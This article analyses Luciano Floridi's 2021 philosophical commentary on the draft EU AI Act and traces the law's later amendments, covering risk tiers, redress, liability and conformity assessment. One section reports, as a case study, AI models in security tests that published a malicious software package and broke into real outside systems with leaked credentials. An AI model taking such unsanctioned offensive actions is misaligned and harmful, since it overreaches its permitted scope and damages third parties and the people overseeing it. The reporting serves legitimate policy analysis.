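# Luciano Floridi's philosophical reading of the draft EU AI Act

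## The letter and the draft law it reads

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal (the draft Act) on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, revised the text and adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the final Act). A month after the proposal appeared, the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote an eight-page comment on it, *The European Legislation on AI* (2021), for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. He examined the view of technology, rights and risk underlying the draft's articles and broadly approved of it.

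At the time, Floridi worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the social effects of digital technology, and at the Alan Turing Institute in London. He now holds posts at Yale University and the University of Bologna. The comment is an editor letter, a short opinion piece by the journal's editor. The journal received and accepted it on 23 May 2021.

Floridi helped to write the guidelines on which the draft was partly based. He had sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of 52 experts that the European Commission set up in 2018, and he mentions this in the letter's opening lines. The memorandum that opens the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) traces the draft's main requirements to that group's ethics guidelines. Floridi praises the draft for adopting the guidelines and for not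 discussing conscious machines, both of which he had worked for inside the group. The improvement he most wants, a way for people harmed by AI to obtain a remedy, comes from AI4People, a project whose 2018 report has Floridi as its first author. His praise is therefore weaker independent evidence than his criticism, though this does not make his reading wrong.

### From a pledge to a proposal

Ursula von der Leyen was elected President of the European Commission on 16 July 2019, having promised legislation on AI within 100 days. Floridi counts the days from the election, which puts the deadline in late October 2019. According to a note on the legal news site JD Supra, written soon after the vote, she meant her first 100 days in office, which began on 1 December 2019 and ended in early March 2020. Floridi thought the plan reasonable but the timetable unrealistic. He guessed that a law would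 need at least a year, longer than either deadline allowed, and in the letter he admits that this guess was optimistic.

The expert group had already laid some of the groundwork. It circulated a first draft of its guidelines in December 2018, revised it after receiving more than 500 submissions, and published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, followed by policy and investment recommendations in June. Floridi recalls being among those who pressed the group to cut passages on "artificial consciousness" from the first draft. The guidelines set out voluntary requirements, such as human oversight and technical robustness, and over 350 organisations tried out a checklist based on them. Some members of the expert group were dissatisfied and said it had dropped the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations under pressure from industry.

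On 19 February 2020, within the 100 days if they are counted from von der Leyen's first day in office, the Commission published a White Paper. A white paper is a policy document that invites comment, so it did not yet fulfil the pledge. This one outlined a risk-based approach, in which AI systems assigned a higher risk face heavier legal duties. The Commission received 1,215 replies by mid-June, most of them in favour of that approach. It then compared a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, a single law for high-risk systems, and a single law for all AI regardless of risk. It chose the law for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which vets the Commission's impact assessments, gave the supporting analysis a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and cleared a heavily revised version only on 21 March 2021. The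 Commission published the proposal a month later, during the COVID-19 pandemic and 21 months after the election.

### What the draft Act lays down

The Commission wrote the draft as a regulation, which binds people and companies in all 27 member states directly. A directive would have set goals and left each state to pass its own law to reach them. Floridi adds that individuals can invoke a right before a national court if a regulation grants it in clear and unconditional terms. The Commission's reasons were more commercial. Some states were already considering their own AI laws, and uniform rules would spare companies from dealing with different ones in each state. The draft rests chiefly on Article 114 of the treaty, which concerns the internal market. Some rules would still vary between states. Each state would write its own rules on penalties, under ceilings that the draft fixes, and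 decide whether its police may use live facial recognition at all in the few cases where the draft would permit it.

The draft sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It prohibits four practices. The first is social scoring, in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and then treats them worse in an unrelated part of life. The draft also bans subliminal manipulation and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, but only where physical or psychological harm is likely. Finally, it bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child.

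High-risk systems are legal, but companies may sell them only if they meet set requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, that EU law already requires an outside inspector to check, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in the draft's Annex III, as ranking job applicants is. Chatbots and deepfakes carry a lighter duty of transparency, which requires that people be told they are talking to a machine or that a video is artificial. The draft imposes no new duties on other systems, such as a program that strips names from court rulings, but encourages codes of conduct for them.

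The European Commission gives two different counts of the risk levels in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). It lists three in the memorandum (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal) and four on its web page for the proposal, where "limited" and "minimal" risk are separate levels.

The largest part of the draft deals with high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's text, a company that wants to sell such software must first set up a process for finding and reducing risks. This process must run for as long as the software is in use and cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The data the company uses to train and test the software must be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The company must also write technical documentation, make the software log its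 own operation, and tell customers how accurate the product is and where it is likely to fail. The design must allow a person to understand the output, overrule it, and stop the system. The software must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy and resist errors and attacks.

The system must then pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. For recruitment software, as for nearly everything else in Annex III, the company carries out the assessment itself. It signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, and enters the system in a public EU database. After the sale, it must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them and repeat the assessment if it substantially changes the product. An independent body assesses medical devices and remote biometric identification systems, though a provider of the latter may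 choose to assess its own system if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications. The European Commission defended self-assessment by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

This procedure, as the Commission acknowledged, comes from product-safety law, the EU rules that let goods onto the market once their maker has shown that they are safe. Floridi never uses the term, and comes closest when he remarks in brackets that a risk-based approach is common in legislation for the internal market.

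National authorities would do most of the enforcement. They could demand a provider's training data and, where they need it, the source code, and they could order a system off the market. Fines for a prohibited practice or a breach of the data requirements could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission expected each country to need between one and 25 full-time staff for this work, which is not many for a law this broad. A new European Artificial Intelligence Board would advise and coordinate, and the Commission would chair it and control its agenda. Floridi suspects in a footnote that the Commission may have more influence over this board than over its counterpart under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, and the draft supports his suspicion. His claim that companies will deal with the EU, "not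 with individual Member States", is less well supported. The rules are common to the whole Union, but under the draft a company under investigation would ordinarily face a national authority. The Commission would review the measures that national authorities take, for instance when another member state objects to one or when the Commission itself considers it contrary to EU law.

### What Floridi set out to judge

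Floridi writes that he is interested in "the philosophy behind the proposal". He does not summarize the draft, since many summaries already existed. He also leaves aside two weaknesses others had pointed out, the definition of AI and the gaps in what he calls the "loop-holy" list of bans.

He does not keep to this entirely, because one of his later criticisms concerns the wording of the ban on manipulation. Leaving out the definition is also a drawback, because what counts as AI is at least as much a philosophical question as a legal one. The draft defines an AI system as software that is developed with techniques listed in an annex and that turns goals set by humans into outputs such as predictions or decisions. Floridi gives his own view only in passing, when he approves of treating AI as a technology for performing tasks.

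Floridi writes on the second page that "the underlying philosophy is commendable, despite some limitations". He calls the draft a good starting point for AI that is ethically sound, legally acceptable, socially equitable and environmentally sustainable, and he considers the EU ideally placed to produce such a law. He is praising the draft's philosophy rather than its legal and technical detail, which he expected Parliament and Council to change. This makes his verdict somewhat hard to refute, since a draft with poor articles could still have an admirable outlook. A fairer test is whether the values he found in the draft create obligations for anyone.

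Floridi begins the letter with the law's form and reach, explaining why it is a regulation, why it applies to AI systems across borders, and why foreign companies are likely to comply. On ethics, he welcomes the protection of human dignity and fundamental rights, objects to the label "human-centric", and asks for stronger means of redress. He then commends the draft for what it omits, above all speculation about AI as a being with a mind or as a legal person. He also criticizes the draft because the term "high-risk" covers both systems that are dangerous when they fail and systems that are dangerous when they work, the ban on manipulation is vague, and the demands on training data are too idealistic. He ends with the EU's other digital laws and a warning that companies may move dubious development abroad and sell the results in Europe.

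### What became of the draft

Floridi thought the legislature might need a couple of years, and recalled that the GDPR had taken four, plus two more before it applied. The AI law took a little over three years. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

By then the Act had gained a chapter, absent from the draft, on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks. The draft assigns risk largely by a system's intended purpose, and such a model has no single purpose. One recital, a numbered paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation, comes closest to addressing these models. It includes suppliers of "pre-trained models" among those who should cooperate with the companies that build on what they supply.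 Floridi does not discuss general-purpose models in his letter, which appeared about 18 months before ChatGPT.

The EU amended the law again through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 and which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems had been due to begin six days later. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of legal commentary, gives their new starting date as 2 December 2027. The transport-technology association ERTICO reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) that the duties for AI built into products such as machinery now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

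The amendment also added to the bans. The European Commission's official page for the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, eight of them in effect since February 2025. The ninth covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), counts this as two new prohibitions and gives their starting date as 2 December 2026.

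As of December 2026, the bans apply, as do the duties on general-purpose models (since August 2025) and the duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes (since August 2026). The high-risk requirements and their conformity assessment, the part of the draft whose concepts Floridi examined most closely, do not apply yet. If the new date holds, they will first apply more than six and a half years after the proposal, longer than the GDPR took.

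## The values the draft protects and who answers for harm

Floridi finds the same ethical foundation in the draft Act as in the GDPR, the protection of human dignity and fundamental rights, and calls this "a very positive feature". But the draft also seems to him more top-down than the GDPR, less flexible, and less focused on citizens and their rights. He gives no examples, so readers would have to check the comparison against the two texts.

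The foundation in dignity appears in the introductory parts of the draft. The recitals appeal to dignity to explain the ban on social scoring, and the Commission's memorandum lists it first among the rights at stake. The GDPR and the draft Act differ in their articles. The GDPR gives people claims against any organisation that processes their data. They can see the data, correct it, sometimes have it erased, and object to its use. They can also complain to an authority, go to court if the authority ignores them, sue the organisation and obtain compensation. The draft Act contains nothing comparable. Its "user" is the organisation that operates the system, such as an employer that buys recruitment software, and the applicants whom the software ranks have no part in the procedure. Floridi is right about this difference and, if anything, understates it.

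The descriptions "top-down" and "less flexible" are harder to defend. The draft prescribes requirements in advance, whereas the GDPR sets broad principles and makes each organisation show how it meets them. But the draft also lets most providers assess their own compliance and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The GDPR still applies whenever an AI system processes personal data, so a job applicant would have had more protection than the draft alone provided.

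Dignity has since helped to justify at least one binding rule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, bases its ban on AI-made intimate images partly on the victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life".

### "Human-centric" and the environment

Floridi dislikes the EU's name for this approach, "human-centric". He argues that it can mean technology should serve humanity, its values and its needs, which nobody denies, so the word adds nothing. It can also mean "anthropocentric", which puts people above everything else, including nature, and he says humanity's obsession with its own importance has already greatly damaged the planet. He calls the term anachronistic but considers the vision behind it sound, because the draft presents AI as a technology that can help fight pollution and climate change.

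The charge of triviality is the weaker half of this argument. Recruitment software serves the employer who buys it and may serve applicants badly. Demanding that it respect applicants as well means taking a side in a conflict of interests, so the demand is not trivial.

The term "human-centric" is ambiguous, but the expert group had already addressed this. The glossary of its 2019 guidelines defines the human-centric approach as one that makes human values central and respects fundamental rights. It adds that this entails consideration for the natural environment, other living beings and future generations. This definition answers much of Floridi's objection, but he does not mention it, although he belonged to the group. Part of his objection still holds, because the glossary gives human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status" and includes other living beings as part of "the human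 ecosystem", so nature still matters mainly in relation to people. The draft Act also used the term without repeating the definition.

Parliament and the Council kept the word and widened the law's aims. According to its opening sentence, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the final Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". The first recital of the 2026 amendment leaves out the environment when it restates these aims, but this does not change the law because the amendment leaves that sentence of Article 1 as it was.

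Few duties follow from the environmental aim, and no provision limits energy use or emissions. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to record or estimate how much energy a model consumes and give the figure on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them. They do not have to publish it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is among the most capable. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that seriously harm the environment, as the draft already required, but this duty can have little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. The Commission must also ask standards bodies for ways to save energy, and companies may sign voluntary codes on sustainability.

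Floridi was therefore right that the environment needed a firmer place in the law, though a different adjective would not have achieved that. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), he still lists environmental impact among the real fears about AI, along with data and who controls what.

### AI as a tool

Floridi also praises the draft for avoiding "sci-fi speculations" and treating AI as a technology for performing tasks, "not as some kind of Frankenstein's monster". For the same reason, he writes, it rules out legal personhood for AI systems, which would let them own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Experts protested in an open letter. Floridi thinks scaremongering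 stories had distracted Parliament and, at first, the expert group.

The draft never mentions legal personhood for AI, so it does not rule it out. It places every duty on a provider, importer, distributor or user. Lacking a mind does not rule out legal personhood either. Companies are legal persons although nobody thinks a company has a mind, and Parliament's suggestion was about paying for damage, not about consciousness. A better argument against electronic persons is that a robot with legal liability and no money would shield the people behind it. Floridi and his colleague Mariarosaria Taddeo made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2018, noting that under Roman law an owner was responsible for damage done by a slave.

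Floridi wants responsibility to rest "entirely with the people who design, manufacture, market, and use" an AI system, and he sees the draft's emphasis on human oversight as consistent with this. The oversight article requires a stop button, and the people in charge must be able to spot anomalies and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Two people must confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These rules make it possible to identify someone who could have intervened, but they do not guarantee that a person who checks hundreds of outputs a day will notice the wrong one.

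The final Act goes further into the subject that Floridi was glad to see left out. It adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures or misuse could harm public health, security or society on a large scale. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. One recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must analyse.

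None of this gives AI a mind or legal personhood, so it does not contradict what Floridi wrote about them. But the EU now regulates self-copying models, which many readers in 2021 would have called science fiction.

### Agency without intelligence

In September 2026 Anthropic, the US maker of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The paper describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

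Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company judged the behaviour reckless but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercise and did not hide their actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, with internet access deliberately switched on, the same model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

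Floridi set out his current view the same month in ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for a foundation of Italian scholars in North America. He argues that AI has broken the long-held assumption that acting well and on purpose requires some understanding of what one is doing. His phone, he says, plays far better chess than he does but understands only as much as his grandmother's coffee pot. He calls this "Agency without Intelligence". He argues that a system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does, so its designers, buyers and operators remain responsible, "however hard it becomes to say which of them". He regards superintelligence as a distraction from "concrete and dull" risks such as bias and poor data governance. Garcia (2026), in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, quotes him as calling the theory of an AI apocalypse a sum of disinformation,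 propaganda, interests and greed.

The thesis separates acting from understanding, and a system can do harm without understanding anything, so harm from systems that escape control remains possible. The abstract of Floridi's Moritz Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI systems as agents that "act effectively" and "carry significant consequences" without understanding or intention. The PyPI incident fits this description whatever one thinks the model believed. A lack of understanding may even make matters worse, since the system cannot recognize that it has gone too far. The thesis does establish that people must answer for the damage. To dismiss loss of control as well, Floridi would have to show that systems without understanding will remain too weak to do great harm, or easy to stop, and his chess example suggests otherwise.

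Others object to the word "escape" itself. Thinking in Public's *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026) argues that people grant AI agents their computing power, money and access, so an agent that runs loose is a failure of governance. Much in Anthropic's account supports this. The tests ran without the safeguards that ship with released models, the open connection was a set-up error, and the instructions never stated which systems were off limits. But the same blog post compares an agent without limits to King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for and lost his family as a result. The comparison fairly describes how people lose control of a system, even when they are to blame.

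Italpress reports that Floridi also speaks of a "good fear" that people should have of such a powerful tool. His position is compatible with the final Act's rules on systemic risk, even if his remarks about the apocalypse suggest little need for them.

The AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that about three weeks after that date the Commission began asking companies how they comply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the Act is sufficient for autonomous agents.

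### Redress

Even if people always bear the responsibility, the law has to settle which people, and what an injured person can demand of them. Floridi's main ethical complaint is that the draft did too little about this. He writes that the draft "could do much more to protect consumers' rights" and should provide stronger measures to redress harms and losses. He argues from the draft's own commercial outlook that if ethics is good for the market, as the Commission assumed, then so is a reliable remedy for harm.

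Floridi quotes the seventh recommendation of the 2018 AI4People report: "Develop a redress process or mechanism to remedy or compensate for a wrong". The report itself was more specific, suggesting an AI ombudsperson to look into allegedly unfair uses, a guided procedure for complaints, and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI.

The complaint largely undercuts Floridi's remark, near the start of the letter, that individuals could invoke clearly worded rights before national courts, though he does not connect the two passages. He states this doctrine, known as direct effect, correctly, but the draft conferred hardly any such rights. A citizen might have relied on one of the bans, for instance against an authority that ran a social scoring scheme, or perhaps on the duty to disclose a chatbot. A rejected job applicant could have invoked almost nothing, because the provider of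 the hiring software owed its duties to the authorities, as is usual in product-safety law.

In its memorandum, the Commission said it expected the required documentation and logs to help people seek redress under other laws. It also announced separate work on liability, so whether injured people would get a remedy depended on laws that did not yet exist.

The final Act closed part of the gap. Anyone who believes that a company or public body has infringed the Act may complain to the national market surveillance authority. This is weaker than a complaint under the GDPR, because the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision and no right to sue an authority that does nothing. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office may also investigate after such a complaint if it supervises the system. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over infringements.

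A person can also demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant can invoke this right in court, but it entitles them only to reasons, not to a new decision or compensation. It is also uncertain when the right takes effect in practice, because it began to apply in August 2026 but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

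Parliament also secured a requirement for fundamental rights impact assessments. Before first using most Annex III systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must describe whom the system will affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The same goes for companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. All of them must send the results to the authority. An ordinary private employer does not have to do an assessment, even if software ranks all its applicants. The 2026 amendment lets organisations reuse parts of any data protection assessment the GDPR already requires of them. The duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights, too, now starts in December 2027.

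### Who pays

None of these provisions gives an injured person compensation, and fines under the Act go to public budgets. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with compensation. It would have kept the usual rule that a claimant must show fault, but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, though the company could have tried to rebut this. These rules would have helped people who cannot examine the system that harmed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

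The EU did pass a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, updating rules that have let consumers claim for damage from defective products since 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* page explains. The new version expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault, and courts may presume some of these when the technology is very complex. The new rules will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

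This is the closest the EU has come to recommendation 7, but it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of private data files. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can claim. Discrimination is not covered, so an applicant rejected by biased software must turn to the GDPR or to national discrimination law. The companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered could not use the directive either, because only natural persons can claim under it and it applies only to products already on the market. They would have to sue under national law and prove fault.

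Such incidents revived the argument in the autumn of 2026. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The comparison suits AI products on sale, which the new directive will cover. She also demanded that a liability act cover testing and development, which would address a gap in the rules.

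Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. This is partly convincing on safety, though much of that rulebook does not apply yet. It does little to address compensation, because the Act contains no rule on damages. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission still stood by the withdrawal.

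## Sorting AI systems by risk

Floridi spends one sentence on the merits of the risk-based approach. He finds it convincing because it is common in internal-market law and fits the view that ethics benefits the market, "not vice versa". The approach is indeed common, as EU rules on machinery and medical devices also demand stricter checks for more dangerous products. These rules show that regulators know how to run such a scheme, but not that it suits harms such as discrimination.

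Ethics benefits the market when the buyer bears the risk. A hospital will pay more for diagnostic software with a good safety record. But an employer who buys software to rank applicants loses little when the software rejects someone unfairly, and may never find out. Its sellers have little commercial reason to protect applicants, so the law has to give them a reason.

### A design borrowed from product safety

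*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces the draft's design to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general model for product rules. Under this model, the law sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, chiefly the European committees CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows their "harmonised standards" can presume that its product complies. The standards bodies therefore have a large say in how much risk is acceptable in practice.

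Fraser and Bello y Villarino show that the draft's article on risk management closely follows the EU regulation on medical devices. Both require makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The device regulation adds that this must not worsen the balance between a device's benefits and risks, but the draft omits that qualification. The Commission had earlier insisted that makers of medical devices disregard cost when they reduce risks. Certifiers then reported that nobody knew where to stop, and some consultants advised companies to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. The final Act requires makers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which is somewhat easier to apply.

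In 2021, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues raised a deeper objection, which Floridi and four co-authors took up in 2023. They argued that the draft treats fundamental rights like technical standards, which a product either meets or does not, such as whether a crane can lift its rated load. But whether an employer may pry into applicants' private lives depends on the reason, the extent of the intrusion and the alternatives, which courts weigh case by case. A company selling hiring software cannot settle this before the sale, because much of the answer depends on the employer.

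This is a good argument against treating a certificate as proof that a system respects rights. It is weaker against the requirements themselves, since documentation and logs can help a court do the weighing later. The draft also leaves some room for judgement, because the remaining risk must be "acceptable". But for most uses listed in Annex III, the company selling the system makes that judgement. Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted regulators and the people affected to take part.

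### Failing to work and being put to work

Floridi's most important conceptual criticism is that the term "high-risk" covers two different kinds of system. Some, such as self-driving cars, are high-risk because people depend on them and suffer if they fail. Others, such as live facial recognition used by the police, are high-risk because of the harm they do when someone uses them unethically. He calls for resilience in "good" systems and resistance to "bad" ones. A regulator who confuses the two could make a harmful system more reliable instead of stopping it.

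Neither example is a typical high-risk system under the draft. Live facial recognition by police belongs to the prohibited tier, as Floridi notes, so it is not evidence that the high-risk tier mixes two things. He could have chosen facial recognition on recorded footage, which the draft listed as high-risk. Self-driving cars fall largely under separate vehicle law. Article 2 of the draft exempts them from its direct requirements and only requires the Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The final Act keeps this arrangement, and the European Union extended it to machinery in 2026.

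His distinction holds despite the poor examples, because his two senses roughly match the two kinds of system in the high-risk tier. Safety components of products are dangerous mainly when they fail. The 2026 amendment defines them as components that serve to prevent or reduce dangers to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. It excludes functions that only add convenience or improve performance. Most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as predicting crime or deciding who receives welfare benefits, can do harm even when the software works. The match is imperfect because Annex III also includes safety components of the water and electricity supply.

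Recruitment software, which is on the list, can do harm in both ways. A company might train a program on its past hiring decisions and use it to choose 50 of 2,000 applicants for interview. The program may fail, for instance by misreading a foreign diploma and rejecting a qualified engineer. Better testing would help with that. But if the company's managers used to prefer men, a program that correctly predicts their choices will prefer men too, and making it more accurate would only reproduce their prejudice more closely.

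Dividing systems into good ones and bad ones is misleading, because resilience and resistance are remedies for different dangers and a single program may need both. The draft provided for resilience by requiring accuracy and robustness. It went some way towards resistance by requiring the company to examine its training data for bias, but it did not make anyone ask whether employers should select people in this way at all.

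Under the draft AI Act, software that scored job candidates' emotions in video interviews would have been a high-risk system that a company could certify and sell. In the final Act, Parliament and the Council banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well.

Floridi also warns that confusion about the kind of risk will make conformity assessment less workable. He is right, because an assessor can measure how often a program misreads diplomas but can't tell from any error rate whether an employer should use it.

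### The lower tiers and the ban on manipulation

Floridi finds it unclear how the draft separates low-risk systems from the rest, and fears loopholes. But the draft was fairly clear that any system it neither banned nor listed as high-risk was free of the strict requirements, however dangerous it might prove. A chatbot that interviews applicants, for example, could be subject both to these requirements and to the duty to disclose that it is a chatbot. Because the two can overlap, some scholars deny that "limited risk" is a separate level.

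The main weakness of the draft's list of high-risk uses was its rigidity. The EU's data protection authorities warned in June 2021 that an exhaustive list would have a "black-and-white effect". Mökander, Axente, Floridi and colleagues (2021) add in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* that the list left out risky uses such as setting insurance premiums. The final Act includes life and health insurance. It also lets some listed systems escape the high-risk tier, which makes the law less rigid but brings back the uncertainty that Floridi complained of.

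Floridi next criticises the ban on manipulation, which he describes as covering systems "intended to distort human behaviour" where physical or psychological harm is probable. He worries that a harsh reading could outlaw harmless products. The quoted phrase comes from a recital, and the binding article was narrower. It required "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", a material distortion of behaviour and likely harm, and few harmless products would have met all three conditions.

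Mökander and colleagues feared the opposite, that such vague language could make the ban meaningless. They point out that digital products constantly nudge people, so the law has to specify which distortions it forbids. Their worry was more realistic, because the draft ban would not have covered a program that openly lied to people, or one that cost them their savings without causing physical or psychological harm.

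The final wording, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), is broader and more exact. It adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and covers systems that have a distorting effect, even an unintended one. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The harm must be significant and reasonably likely, but it can be of any kind, including financial. A recital adds that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation, which addresses much of Floridi's concern. Courts will still have to decide what "appreciably" and "significant" mean.

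### Training data without errors

Floridi calls the draft's demands on training data too idealistic and points out that every public database has gaps and mistakes. He quotes recital 44, which says that data sets should be "sufficiently relevant, representative and free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. He assumes that "sufficiently" qualifies only "relevant", because he thinks the whole sentence would otherwise be too vague.

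The binding rule in Article 10(3) of the draft was stricter than the recital because it made the same four demands without the word "sufficiently" or any reference to the system's purpose. Floridi's complaint was therefore stronger than his quotation makes it seem. Mökander and colleagues quote the article itself and explain that companies will treat an impossible standard as a box to tick.

The final Article 10(3) requires data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible ...". This removes the impossible demand but does not set the thresholds Floridi wanted, below which the quality of the data would be unacceptable. A threshold might allow wrong entries in no more than 2% of the records. Under the final wording, a company with poor sources can do its best, miss any such threshold and still argue that it complies.

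Thresholds would be easier to check, but they would have to come from standards for each field because no single figure could suit both tumour scans and job applications. They would also miss prejudice in recruitment data, since a complete and accurate record of prejudiced hiring decisions contains no errors in the ordinary sense.

### Checking conformity

Mökander and colleagues describe the draft as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system, although the draft seldom uses the word "auditing". They distinguish audits of a system's purpose, its code and its effects. The conformity assessment before sale combines elements of the first two, and the monitoring that companies must do afterwards adds the third. This monitoring matters most for systems that keep learning while in use, because their behaviour can change after the assessment.

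Internal auditors can see how a company builds its system and influence the design early, but they may collude with colleagues, while outside auditors are more independent but often see less. The paper accepts the Commission's case for self-assessment but wants stronger safeguards, because companies can cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Under the draft, the public would learn that a hiring program had passed its assessment, but not how. The paper suggests publishing the assessments, including design trade-offs, and having independent auditors occasionally check a company's quality management.

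The paper also misreads Article 43 of the draft as circular, claiming that a company may assess its own system only if the system already complies, which the company cannot know before the assessment. Article 43 offers a choice of procedure only for biometric systems, and that choice depends on the use of harmonised standards. The final Act keeps this rule, and a recital of the European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor.

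More pressingly, most of the standards do not exist yet. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the committees missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026). Companies can assess themselves without harmonised standards, but they then have to work out what counts as "sufficiently representative" data or an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

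### Rating scenarios

In 2023 Floridi and four co-authors proposed an alternative to sorting AI by field of use. The Act, they argued, fixes a system's risk in advance and so overestimates it in some cases and underestimates it in others. They adapted a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, and applied it to particular scenarios. The model has four components:

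- Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as biased data.
- Exposure is what could suffer, including values such as privacy.
- Vulnerability is what makes people or institutions easier to harm, such as poverty or a lack of supervision.
- Response is whatever already reduces the risk, such as human oversight or existing law.

Each component depends on several factors, which may add up, make one another worse, or trigger one another in a chain. An opaque model, for example, can become unpredictable and then unmanageable. The assessor also weighs the values the system endangers against those it serves, and asks whether a milder rule would protect people equally well. National authorities would construct the scenarios, and the result would decide whether a system is banned, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk.

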